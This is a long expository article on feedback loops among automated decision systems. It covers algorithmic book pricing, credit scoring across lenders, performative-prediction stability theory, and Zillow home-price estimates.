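# Feedback loops among automated decision systems: how errors are corrected, entrenched or amplified

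## How automated decision systems come to learn from one another

A decision system is software that turns data about a case into a price, a score, an approval or another action, with or without a person signing off. Banks use these systems to grant loans, insurers to set premiums, property websites to estimate home values, and online shops to price their stock. A feedback loop exists when a system's output changes the data that the same system, or another one, later learns from or acts on. Refusing a loan leaves the lender with no record of whether the applicant would have repaid it. A published home estimate can shift the price a seller asks, and one shop's price is an input to its rival's pricing software. An error that enters such a loop can fade, persist or grow. Researchers in machine learning, economics and control theory have mostly studied parts of the subject separately, under names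 such as performative prediction (the study of predictions that change what they predict), hidden feedback and algorithmic pricing.

### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

One of the simplest recorded loops ran on Amazon in April 2011. Michael Eisen's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) describes how a researcher in his biology laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Eisen kept reloading the page and found that once a day a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

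Each rule made some sense alone. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin. But together the two rules multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. At that rate, a price doubles roughly every three rounds, and ten rounds take it from $2,198,177.95 to $23,698,655.93, the listing's peak on April 18.

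The figure 1.268 is this loop's gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a small error. If bordeebook's price is a dollar too high today, it will be about $1.27 too high after the next round. Errors shrink when the gain's absolute value is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. A negative gain also reverses the error's sign on each trip. For errors in this loop to shrink, bordeebook would have had to keep its markup under about 0.17 percent.

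On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Somebody had noticed, but lowering the price did not change the gain, the factor by which prices rose each round. If both rules had stayed in force, the more expensive copy would have returned to its peak price after about 51 rounds, or seven weeks.

Neither rule learned anything. Each program acted on the other's output without fitting a model to it, and the multipliers stayed the same throughout the week Eisen followed them, although hardly anyone can have been buying at those prices.

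### How a decision comes back as data

When a system learns from new data, an error can persist in its model. For example, a lender may use a model to predict from an applicant's records whether the applicant will repay. The lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above some threshold, later adds their repayment outcomes to its data, and refits the model, a step known as retraining. If a past decision has skewed the new cases, the refitted model carries that skew into its predictions for every later applicant. If the new cases would have been the same whatever the lender decided, there is no such feedback loop.

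In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) used control engineers' block diagrams to map the path from a population to a decision. They identified five blocks that the decision can affect in turn, and checked this classification against 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions.

In a sampling loop, a decision changes who appears in later data. Speech-recognition products have worked worse for non-native speakers. Some of those speakers stop using the product, so later recordings come mainly from native speakers, and the next model may work even worse for the people who left. In an individual loop, a decision changes the person. For example, a site that recommends political news may change the reader's opinion, which it was trying to predict. In a feature loop, a decision changes only the record of the person. A borrower who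 repays a loan gets a higher credit score and one who defaults gets a lower score, so approving the loan alters an input to the next decision, whether or not the borrower's ability to pay has changed.

In an outcome loop, a decision changes the event that the system is meant to predict. For example, a lender may accept a risky applicant at a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This creates a feedback loop only if the lender then uses that default to retrain or test its model. In the remaining type, the model loop, decisions affect which cases enter the training data. A lender observes repayment only among people who got a loan, just as a police force records crime only where it patrols. Such records are known as selective labels.

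Lending can involve all five at once, since loan decisions also affect who applies and how creditworthy people become. People may also respond deliberately. An applicant who opens several credit lines to look better on paper changes only the features. Pagan and colleagues call this an adversarial loop. The remedy depends on which route is at work. A bank can fill the gap in its training data by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, but this doesn't address defaults that its own interest rates cause.

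### Loops that pass through other firms

In most of these examples, a firm's decisions feed directly back into its own system. In the book-pricing example, each seller's price affected its own software only through the other seller's price. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers gave these two cases names that are still used, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. In a direct feedback loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, while in a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other indirectly, through the world. For example, an improvement or a bug in one investment company's stock-market model may change how another company's model bids and buys. Sculley and colleagues also warned of "undeclared consumers", systems that read a model's output from a log or a file without the model's operators knowing.

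That paper gave a warning from practice without measurements, but credit files provide some. Suppose lender A cuts a cardholder's limit while the balance stays the same. Utilisation (the share of the limit in use) rises, which tends to lower the credit score that lender B receives. The US consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, examined such cuts in about five million credit records in *New report explores the impact of credit card line decreases on consumers*. The median cut removed about 75 percent of the credit on the card. Median utilisation of the card reached 94 percent for every group below the top score tier, and rose from 37 to 78 percent in the top tier.

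About 67 percent of the people whose limits fell had no recent card delinquency. Their median scores dropped by 1 to 12 points around the time of the cut, compared with 33 to 87 points for people with a recent delinquency. The CFPB reports only that the score drops coincided with the cuts, so part of the drop may reflect whatever trouble prompted the cut. More importantly for lender B, a credit report does not show whether lender A cut the limit because of the consumer's risk or for internal reasons.

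*High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2017), a British study, comes closer to showing cause and effect. It used the files of a lender whose typical first loan was £200 for six months, at average annualised rates above 700 percent. The lender's branches assigned applicants to loan officers at random, and some officers approved more readily than others, so chance made otherwise similar people more or less likely to get a loan. Taking the loan lowered the average borrower's credit score by 4.7 percent within the quarter, even though repayment did not worsen in that quarter.

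The published version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2020), reports that the loan also reduced later bank credit. People whose files already marked them as high risk showed neither effect, which suggests that the damage came from what the loan signalled to other lenders and not from the burden of repaying it. The 2017 draft found more defaults later, which would have made the lower score partly self-fulfilling. But the published abstract reports no effect on future repayment, and if so, the score fell without any matching change in behaviour. The first decision in this chain was human, since the loan officers had full discretion, and the signal then reached other lenders through the credit file.

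A firm could easily miss a loop of this kind. To lender B, a score that fell because of lender A looks the same as a score that fell because the borrower is in difficulty. B's records contain the score and B's own decision, but nothing about A's model. Testing either model alone won't reveal the loop either, because the gain is the product of factors from different companies, as it was with 0.9983 and 1.270589. Eisen could multiply those two because Amazon displayed both prices on one page, but no such page exists for lenders. Sculley and colleagues point out that loops are also harder to detect when they build up gradually, for instance because the models update infrequently.

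How much one firm's model affects another's data depends on how their customers are connected. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes banks that compete for the same customers, banks with separate customers who pay attention to what other banks do, and banks whose customers are wholly isolated from one another. One bank's model can shift another's data in the first two settings but not in the third. The Bank of England's 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* raises a related concern that risks to the financial system can arise even when each firm manages its own risks well.

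### What a loop does to an error

A feedback loop corrects an error when it returns evidence against the error, which then shrinks. It entrenches an error when it settles on a distorted value that its own data no longer contradict. It amplifies an error when the error grows with each pass through the loop until something outside the loop stops it.

Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend. A model predicted each user's interest from past clicks, and the platform recommended the item if the prediction exceeded 0.5. The platform retrained the model after every round. In one run both groups were equally interested, but the recorded feature understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each new click updated the record with accurate information, and the bias was close to zero after 50,000 steps. The feedback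 loop corrected the error because the information from new clicks did not depend on it.

Another run began with a model that predicted 0.5 for everybody, and the platform collected data only on users it recommended the item to. The model soon became accurate for the group with more interest in the item. It stayed inaccurate for the other group for a long time, and improved only because noise in the records occasionally pushed someone in that group over the threshold. So a loop can correct the same initial error quickly for some people and very slowly for others.

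In a third run, the error grew and then stopped growing by itself. Users who got no recommendation left the platform, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The less interested group fell from 504 members to 89 in 10,000 steps and then stayed there. Gain may exceed 1 near the starting point and drop below 1 as the error grows and the system approaches some limit. The book prices had no built-in limit. Without one, the loop's speed determines how far an error grows before anyone steps in. The booksellers' loop took a day per round. In the flash crash of 2010, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites as a loop among trading algorithms, the agents acted much faster than the people overseeing them.

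A gain below 1 is no guarantee of a correct value, however. It guarantees only that the loop comes to rest. Suppose that on every trip a valuation system keeps 80 percent of its existing error and some steady bias adds another $1,000. The error climbs to $5,000, since 80 percent of 5,000 plus 1,000 is 5,000 again, and there it stays. Knock the estimate off that level and it will return to it. (The next section deals with the conditions under which retraining comes to rest at all.)

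### Accurate predictions of a distorted value

Prediction error is the difference between a system's prediction and the outcome then observed, which includes any effect of the prediction itself. Distortion is the difference between the value a loop settles on and a stated benchmark, such as the value that would have emerged without the systems' influence or the price that competing sellers would have charged. A firm's own logs are enough to compute prediction error, but measuring distortion requires a benchmark from outside the loop, and people may reasonably disagree about which one to use.

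In a further run by Pagan and colleagues, recommending the item raised the chance of a click by 20 percent, and leaving it out lowered the chance by as much. The model started out unbiased and was then retrained on users' clicks. After about 10,000 steps, its predictions were roughly 0.2 above the true interest of one group and 0.2 below that of the other. The paper calls this gap "prediction error" because it takes interest as the target, but the retrained model predicted clicks correctly. Users kept receiving recommendations because they had clicked on earlier ones, whether or not they were interested in the item.

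*Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) describes a simulated tutoring system that mistook a student's trouble with language for a failure to grasp the concepts, and set easier work. The student did well on the easier work, as predicted, so the data did not contradict the system's low estimate of the student's understanding. According to the theoretical model in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023), home-price algorithms can also come to underestimate their own error once their estimates influence sales.

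*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited die sooner, the difference in survival between the groups widens, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as before. In the paper's numerical experiments, the standard measure of this ability, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, sometimes rose by more than 0.1 after a harmful deployment.

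Conversely, a model can appear less accurate because it helped patients. If doctors who previously treated nobody start giving an effective drug to the patients with the highest predicted risk, fewer of those patients fall ill, and the model's measured accuracy drops as a result. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would be inclined to withdraw the model.

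## When repeated retraining settles down and when it runs away

When a model's predictions get worse because its data have changed, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. But if the model caused the change, the retrained model will change the data again, and the cycle may never end. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out conditions under which it ends.

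Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source, and looks for the model with the lowest average loss (a score for how far predictions miss) on them. In performative prediction, the source depends on the model. Deploying a model with parameters θ yields data from a distribution D(θ), which covers both the people who turn up and what happens to them. The developer doesn't know the rule D, and sees only data from models it has deployed. The basic framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data distribution, whatever came before it. This is a simplification, since a listener's taste in music, for example, may depend on years of past recommendations.

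In the basic version, each retraining uses only the data from the latest model. Retraining leaves a model unchanged if it is already the best fit to the data it produces. Researchers call such a model "performatively stable".

### One learner, then two

Suppose a forecaster predicts a single number, and the outcome is 100 plus 0.6 times the prediction. If it first predicts 100, the outcome is 160. It retrains on that and predicts 160, and the outcome is 196. The next predictions are 196, 217.6 and 230.6, and they approach 250, where the prediction matches the outcome (100 + 0.6 × 250 = 250). Each round multiplies the distance from 250 by the gain, 0.6, so the initial distance of 150 falls below 1 in ten rounds.

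The example can be extended to a second forecaster that predicts the same outcome with the same method. The outcome is then 100 plus g times the sum of all deployed predictions. With g still at 0.6, two forecasters who both start at 100 see an outcome of 220, then 364, then about 537. An error shared by both grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, so an error of 1 becomes about 6.2 after ten rounds. Either forecaster would have settled down alone using the same method. A stable point still exists mathematically, at −500, but even a small departure from it grows. With g at exactly 0.5, there is no stable point, and both predictions rise by 100 every round.

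When g is 0.3, two forecasters have a combined gain of 0.6 and their predictions settle at 250, as one forecaster's did when g was 0.6. Those predictions are exactly right, although the outcome would be 100 without the forecasters' influence.

### The condition for several learners

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the framework to learners who share an environment. One of their examples is a set of navigation apps that forecast travel times on the same roads, where the actual times depend on the routes that all the apps recommend. A stable point is now a set of models, each of which is the best fit to the data that the whole set produces. Narang and colleagues proved that exactly one such set exists, and that simultaneous retraining converges to it, whenever

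ρ = √( Σᵢ (βᵢγᵢ/α)² ) < 1,

where the sum runs over the learners. The symbols have the following meanings:

- α is the curvature of the loss: the least amount by which its slope grows as a learner moves one unit away from its best fit. If α is large, a small change in the data barely moves the best fit.
- βᵢ is the most that the slope of learner i's loss can change when its data shift by one unit.
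- γᵢ is the furthest that learner i's data can shift when the deployed models, taken together, change by one unit. The measure of the shift is the "earth mover's" distance, the average distance over which one would have to carry probability to turn the old distribution into the new one.

A credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues gives γ a concrete meaning. Applicants change the features they can control, such as the number of open credit lines, by a constant times the weight the model puts on each feature. The constant is larger when features are easier to change, and a larger constant means that a change of model shifts the data more.

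The ratio βᵢγᵢ/α therefore caps how far learner i's best fit can move per unit of change in the deployed models. The proof turns this into a statement about the whole set. Take two sets of deployed models, x and x′, and call the sets that retraining produces from them y and y′. Since y′ is the best fit to the data from x′, the slope of the loss at y′ on those data is zero. Swap in the data from x while staying at y′. Only the data have changed, so the slope is now at most √(Σ βᵢ²γᵢ²) times the distance between x and x′. But y is the best fit to the data from x, and curvature makes the slope at y′ at least α times the distance between y and y′. Putting the two bounds together gives

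distance(y, y′) ≤ ρ × distance(x, x′).

If ρ is below 1, a round of retraining brings any two sets of models closer together. A standard result, Banach's fixed-point theorem, then does the rest: a map that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor leaves exactly one point unchanged, and repeated use of the map leads there from any start. (The argument assumes that each learner's best fit is free to move; limits on the allowed models need slightly more care but don't change the result.)

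So ρ is an upper bound on the loop gain, and in the forecasting example it equals the gain. With half the squared error as the loss, α and βᵢ are both 1. The outcome changes by at most g√2 times the combined distance the two predictions move, so γᵢ = g√2 and ρ = √(2g² + 2g²) = 2g. That gives 1.2 for g = 0.6 and 0.6 for g = 0.3, as before. With n forecasters, ρ = ng.

Convergence can also be too slow to be much use. At a gain of 0.6, cutting an error to a hundredth of its size takes about nine rounds, but at 0.99 it takes about 460. Limited samples also make convergence harder to guarantee. For retraining on finite data, Perdomo and colleagues needed their single-learner version of ρ to be below one half, and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the data.

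### When the condition fails

A value of ρ above 1 doesn't prove that retraining will run away, because the formula adds up influence without regard to which learner influences which. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) instead arranges the influences in a matrix, where each entry measures how strongly learner j's model can move learner i's best fit. It replaces ρ with the matrix's spectral radius, the long-run factor by which an error is multiplied on each pass through the network. If the spectral radius is below 1, retraining converges.

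Suppose two lenders, A and B, each see data shaped only by the other's model, with strength 0.8 in both directions. Then ρ is √(0.64 + 0.64), or about 1.13, and the older condition fails. But the spectral radius is 0.8, so errors still shrink by a fifth each round. If influence runs only from A to B, the spectral radius is zero however strong the influence is, because an error in A's model reaches B and goes no further.

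When the spectral radius is above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed systems in which learners with only local information build up losses in proportion to time, whatever learning rule they use. This holds over a limited horizon, which lengthens as the spectral radius approaches 1. These systems are a worst case, and some others above the threshold still settle. For example, if one forecaster's prediction raises the outcome by 0.8 per unit and another's lowers it by 0.8, the two influences cancel as soon as both have retrained on the same outcome. The spectral radius is still 1.6, because the matrix records only the sizes of the influences.

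Whether repeated retraining settles down depends on the curvature of the loss as well as on how strongly the model influences the data. Perdomo and colleagues gave an example in which the loss is a straight-line function of the model's parameter, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Such a loss is always lowest at one end of the range. If the model shifts the data towards the sign of its current parameter, the loss is lowest at the opposite end, so retraining jumps between 1 and −1 for ever, however weak the influence.

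A developer can add curvature by penalising large parameters, which raises α and lowers ρ. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that the penalty may also remove the stable points the developer was looking for. This happens to the runaway pair of forecasters if each is given a penalty that raises α from 1 to 1.5, so that it predicts two thirds of the last outcome. The gain falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and the forecasts settle at about 333 while the outcome settles at 500, which leaves them permanently too low by about 167.

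The developer needs some idea of β and γ to choose the penalty, but doesn't know how the population will respond. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, estimate the combined effect from loss gradients during retraining and adjust α to match. Later sections cover measured gains in housing and how to estimate the gain of a live system.

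### Smaller steps and larger crowds

A learner can move only part of the way towards the new best fit at each retraining. Whether this helps depends on whether outcomes move in the same direction as predictions or in the opposite direction. In the runaway example, they move in the same direction. Half-steps lower the gain from 1.2 to 1.1, and smaller steps bring it closer to 1 but never below it. Fitting all past outcomes with equal weight also amounts to taking ever smaller steps. An error of 1 then grows to about 1.75 in ten rounds, compared with 6.2 with full steps, and it keeps growing.

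Outcomes can also move against predictions. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic on one road may send drivers to another. If g is −0.6 and there are two forecasters, full retraining has a gain of −1.2, so each round overshoots the stable point by more than the last. With half-steps, the gain is −0.1 and the error nearly disappears in two or three rounds.

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied many learners in a setting of this second kind. Each learner predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features, with weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1. Each learner's model pushes the outcome in the opposite direction with its own strength, and these strengths add up to the total influence, L. For a hedge fund, the strength might be the capital it can trade with. Each round, the learners multiply every weight by a factor that depends on the slope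 of the loss, then rescale the weights to add up to 1 again. The learning rate, η, sets the size of this step.

For a given total influence, the models converge to the stable point if all the learning rates are small enough and not too unequal. The theorem also has some technical conditions, such as that the procedure's resting points are isolated from one another. In this particular setting, the stable point also gives the lowest total loss.

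The second theorem holds the learning rate fixed and lets the influence grow. With two features and a common rate, the system is chaotic above some level of total influence, and lowering the rate raises that level but doesn't remove it. Chaotic here has the formal meaning given by the mathematicians Li and Yorke, that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and repeatedly move apart. Total influence can be large because a few learners are powerful or because there are many of them. A low learning rate therefore doesn't prevent chaos if enough learners join and each keeps its rate fixed.

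The mechanism is overshooting. When all learners start from the same model, one number describes the whole system: the weight p on the first feature. Its update rule is

p → p / ( p + (1 − p) · exp( a(p − b) ) ),

where b is the stable weight and a is proportional to η(1 + L). Near the stable point, the loop gain is 1 − a·b(1 − b). In one of the simulations by Piliouras and Yu, L is 14 and η is 0.05, which makes a equal to 15, and b is 0.7. The gain is then about −2.15, so a small error changes sign and more than doubles in each round. The weight can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so the error doesn't grow for ever either. From a start at 0.2, the rule gives roughly 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96, and goes on without settling. For the gain to lie between −1 and 1, the learning rate would have to be below about 0.032, and the larger L is, the lower this limit.

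The swings persisted when the learners estimated the slope from small random samples. The theorem covers one kind of learning rule in a simplified market, and its proof leaves out the perfectly balanced case, in which b approaches one half. In *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019), Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues analysed the same formula for commuters choosing between two roads. They found that a balanced system flips between two states instead of becoming chaotic.

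### Decisions made at a threshold

The ρ condition requires that a small change in a model produce only a small change in the data. Many decision systems violate this by design. For example, a school may offer help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff, and a student just under the cutoff may then do much better than one just above it. A tiny change in the prediction that moves a student across the cutoff can therefore cause a large change in the outcome.

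Perdomo and colleagues considered a model that predicts a single number between 0 and 1. If the prediction is above 1/2, the outcome is 0, and otherwise it is 1, so no prediction is stable. A model that starts by predicting 0 and is retrained on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and every prediction is as wrong as possible.

A learner that fits all past outcomes predicts their average. If it also starts at 0, its predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, and they continue to approach 1/2. Its average squared error falls towards 1/4, compared with 1 for the learner that uses only the latest outcome. The outcomes still alternate between 1 and 0, however, because the predictions still rise above the cutoff every other round, though by less and less.

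### Hard to find, yet reachable on average

Even when a stable model exists, finding it may be impractical. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ is just above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a generally efficient method. The best-known problem in the class is finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with several players, which is a set of strategies where no player gains by changing only their own. The result holds even with a squared-error loss and data that respond linearly to the model.

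Simple algebra gave the stable point of −500 in the forecasting example because there was only one number to find and no limits on it. The difficulty arises when a model has many parameters and each must stay within bounds, because one must work out which of them end up at a bound. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that in the worst case any method needs exponentially many rounds of retraining, so a cleverer retraining schedule won't avoid this in general. Efficient methods still exist if ρ exceeds 1 by a small enough margin for the desired precision, but plain retraining isn't one of them.

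Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. Their learner keeps every model it has deployed and picks one at random for each new prediction. The mixture is approximately stable if no single model would have a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. In the threshold example, the mixture of all the averages is stable in this sense, though no individual prediction is.

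The result holds for any learner with "no regret". Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data, and a no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof uses the fact that each round's data come from the model then in use. The learner's average loss over all rounds is therefore the mixture's loss on its own data, apart from sampling noise that averages out. If regret after T rounds is R, no single model could have improved on that average by more than R/T on the same data, so the mixture is within R/T of being stable.

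The proof assumes nothing about how people respond to the models, so it allows both thresholds and strong influence. It also extends to several learners. If each uses a no-regret method on its own data, the round-by-round record of all their models is approximately stable, without any condition like ρ < 1. Fitting all past data is a no-regret method for losses with enough curvature, but fitting only the latest data is not. In the threshold example, the learner that alternated between 0 and 1 averaged a loss of 1, whereas a constant 1/2 would have averaged 1/4, so its regret grew in every round.

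In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo also counted how many models a learner has to deploy. They note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of deployments their procedure needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. If ρ is at most 1, the learner can replace the resulting mixture of models with their average, which is also stable.

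The guarantee can fail if the loss isn't convex, meaning that it isn't bowl-shaped and can have separate low points. Farina and Perdomo constructed a loss of this kind for which every possible mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4.

### Stable on average, chaotic from day to day

The mixture result seems to conflict with the chaos theorem. Farina and Perdomo guarantee approximate stability for any number of no-regret learners, however strongly they influence the data, but the learners studied by Piliouras and Yu never settle, even though they use a standard method from the no-regret literature.

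Chotibut and colleagues proved that in their road-choice model, the long-run average traffic on each road exactly equals its equilibrium value, even when daily traffic is chaotic. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018) gives the same result for the formula itself, from every starting point strictly between 0 and 1. In the simulation above, the weight therefore averages its stable value of 0.7 in the long run (the first eleven rounds already average 0.71). But the learners' regret stays large. A fixed learning rate doesn't guarantee the no-regret property when the influence is large, so the mixture theorem doesn't apply.

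In the simulated case, the mixture falls short of stability by 10(1 + 2L) times the variance of the weight, or 290 times the variance when L is 14. This shortfall is zero only if the weight stops moving. So the average of the models can be exactly stable while the mixture of the same models is not.

If the learners lower their learning rates over time, regret per round goes to zero and the guarantee holds again. But Chotibut and colleagues found that with many commuters, the system can first go through an arbitrarily long chaotic period. They also found that a slowly growing number of commuters can keep the system chaotic forever, even as the rates fall.

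The two theorems are therefore compatible but describe different things. The mixture theorem concerns a whole period in hindsight, whereas an applicant or a driver meets only the model in use that day. Suppose two roads are equally good and nearly everyone switches from one to the other every day. On average, each road carries half the traffic, as it should. But on any given day almost everyone is on the same road, and the average delay is about twice what an even split would cause. If a firm simply deploys its newest model instead of picking at random among the older ones, the theorem gives no assurance about that model.

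### Stable and still distorted

A gain below 1 can still leave the value distorted. In the forecasting example with g = 0.3, the distortion grows with the number of forecasters long before the loop becomes unstable.

| Forecasters | Loop gain | Value where they settle | Distortion, compared with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 143 | 43 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 250 | 150 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 4 | 1.2 | none | grows without limit |

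The final prediction error is zero in the first three cases. Each forecaster's own influence per unit of prediction is the same throughout, so a firm that studied only its own effect on the outcome would find no change when the third forecaster arrived.

A stable model can also be a bad one by the developer's own measure. Perdomo and colleagues define a second target, the performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest loss once its effect on the data is included. They prove that stable models and performative optima are close together when the model's influence on the data is weak relative to the curvature of the loss, but otherwise they can be far apart. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic stress that retraining leads at best to a stable model, which may have a very high loss. Farina and Perdomo note that in some constructed cases the stable model has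 the highest loss of any model.

Minimising the loss doesn't remove the distortion, though, and can add to it. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the stable model and the performative optimum with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With illustrative numbers in their formulas, one type of coin lands heads with probability 0.70 if the model has no influence. The stable model predicts 0.75, and the true probability becomes 0.75. The performative optimum has a lower loss, but it predicts about 0.83 and moves the true probability further from 0.70, to about 0.77. It overstates the chance of heads because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the overstatement raises it.

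More data of the same kind won't expose the distortion either. Once two forecasters with g = 0.3 have settled, every round records two predictions of 250 and an outcome of 250. The record would be identical if the predictions had no influence and the outcome had always been 250. Telling these cases apart requires changing the predictions. If both forecasters predicted 10 less for one round, the outcome would drop to 244 if the predictions influenced it and stay at 250 if they didn't.

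## Home-price estimates that feed on the sales they influence

Zillow, a US property website, publishes an estimate of market value, called the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. Its software finds similar homes that are listed or recently sold and averages their prices. Estate agents do much the same with a handful of homes, while Zillow may use hundreds. In March 2022, Zillow reported a median error of 1.9 percent for homes on the market and 6.9 percent for other homes. The error is smaller for listed homes partly because their estimates take the asking price into account.

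### One house around the loop

Suppose the owners of a house in Pittsburgh decide to sell. They look up the Zestimate and set an asking price with it in mind. As soon as the listing appears, Zillow's software moves the estimate towards the asking price. Buyers see both figures and make their offers. The software then uses the sale price to estimate the values of similar homes, whose owners may look up those estimates when they decide to sell.

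In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) measured these steps in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. They collected Zillow's pages for about 800,000 homes roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Their main sample contains about 38,500 homes that came up for sale.

A house's estimate and asking price may both be high because of something the researchers can't see, such as a good street, so one didn't necessarily cause the other. Fu and colleagues therefore used three updates that Zillow made to its algorithm in April, June and October 2019, each of which abruptly changed most estimates although the houses hadn't changed. They used only the part of the change that they could predict from recorded features, such as floor area or roof type. The method works as long as buyers and sellers didn't revalue the same features in the same way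 at the same time.

A 1 percent higher estimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733 percent. On a $200,000 house, an estimate $10,000 too high would add about $7,300 to the asking price. When Fu and colleagues used only homes listed within about a month of an update, where the method is most reliable, the effect was 0.579 percent.

The estimate had a much smaller direct effect on the sale price. With the asking price held fixed, a 1 percent higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081 percent. This figure comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas doesn't require sellers to disclose sale prices. Without the June update, it drops to 0.054 percent and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Algorithm Interactions* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022), used a different method, based on comparable homes that the seller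 was unlikely to know about. It found increases of 0.66 percent in the asking price and 0.26 percent in the sale price, so the effect on asking prices is better established.

### Why errors faded in the simulation

Fu and colleagues put their estimates into a simulation of 10,000 similar homes, each of which would sell for 100 if there were no Zestimate. Every week, a few homes came on the market. The Zestimate for homes not yet listed was the average of the latest asking and sale prices, adjusted for the usual gap between the two. In week 21, the researchers raised all the Zestimates by an average of 20 percent. Asking and sale prices jumped, then returned to their old levels after about 60 weeks. When they instead raised one week's sale prices by 20 percent, the effect disappeared in about 20 weeks.

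Fu and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that each measured effect, from estimate to asking price to sale price and back, is below 1, so the loop gain is too. The second is that averaging over comparable homes cancels opposite errors. If 25 sale prices have unrelated errors of typically $10,000, their average is typically off by $2,000. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the homes share, so whether those errors shrink depends only on the loop gain.

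The simulation probably understates that gain because its sale prices respond directly to the estimate, by 0.081, but not to the asking price. In the study's own data, a 1 percent higher asking price went with a 0.939 percent higher sale price. An error in the estimate can therefore reach the sale price through the asking price, with a strength of 0.733 × 0.939, or about 0.69. The direct effect adds between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on how much of the original error remains in the estimate after the listing, which brings the gain to roughly 0.7 to 0.8. This figure is uncertain because Fu and colleagues didn't isolate the causal effect of asking prices, but it is still below 1.

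The difference matters for speed. With a gain of 0.08, a shared error would almost disappear after one sale. With 0.8, it would take ten rounds to fall to about a tenth. Homes in the sample took over 70 days on average from listing to closing, so ten rounds of completed sales would last about two years. (Asking prices reach other homes' estimates sooner than that.)

Zillow also tends to hide estimates that are far from the asking price. When Fu and colleagues added this rule to the simulation, prices recovered faster.

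### The Covid test

Fu and colleagues ran a test on real prices using the declaration of a national emergency in March 2020. Homes that were already listed but had not yet found a buyer had asking prices set before the shock, so the ratio of sale price to asking price showed how hard it had hit each zip code. The researchers removed the part of the ratio they could explain by the features of the homes and the area, and subtracted the same measure for 2019. They then followed homes listed later, comparing zip codes that had an unexpectedly good spring with those that had an unexpectedly bad one.

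The price gap between the two groups eventually shrank, whereas it would have lasted or widened if the loop had entrenched the shock. Asking prices in the luckier zip codes were about 4 percent higher for homes listed in May and June and 5 percent higher for those listed in July and August. The gap then fell to between 2 and 3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero in these data. The gap in sale prices was nearly 5 percent for homes listed in May and June and had vanished for those listed at the end of the year.

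These results fit the simulation and show no sign of runaway growth, but they are weaker evidence against a lasting effect. For homes listed in November and December, the Zestimate before listing was still 4 percent higher in the luckier zip codes, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. That is consistent with no gap, but also with the 5.6 percent gap right after the declaration. The test also compares one group of zip codes with another, so it could not detect a loop that raised prices equally in both.

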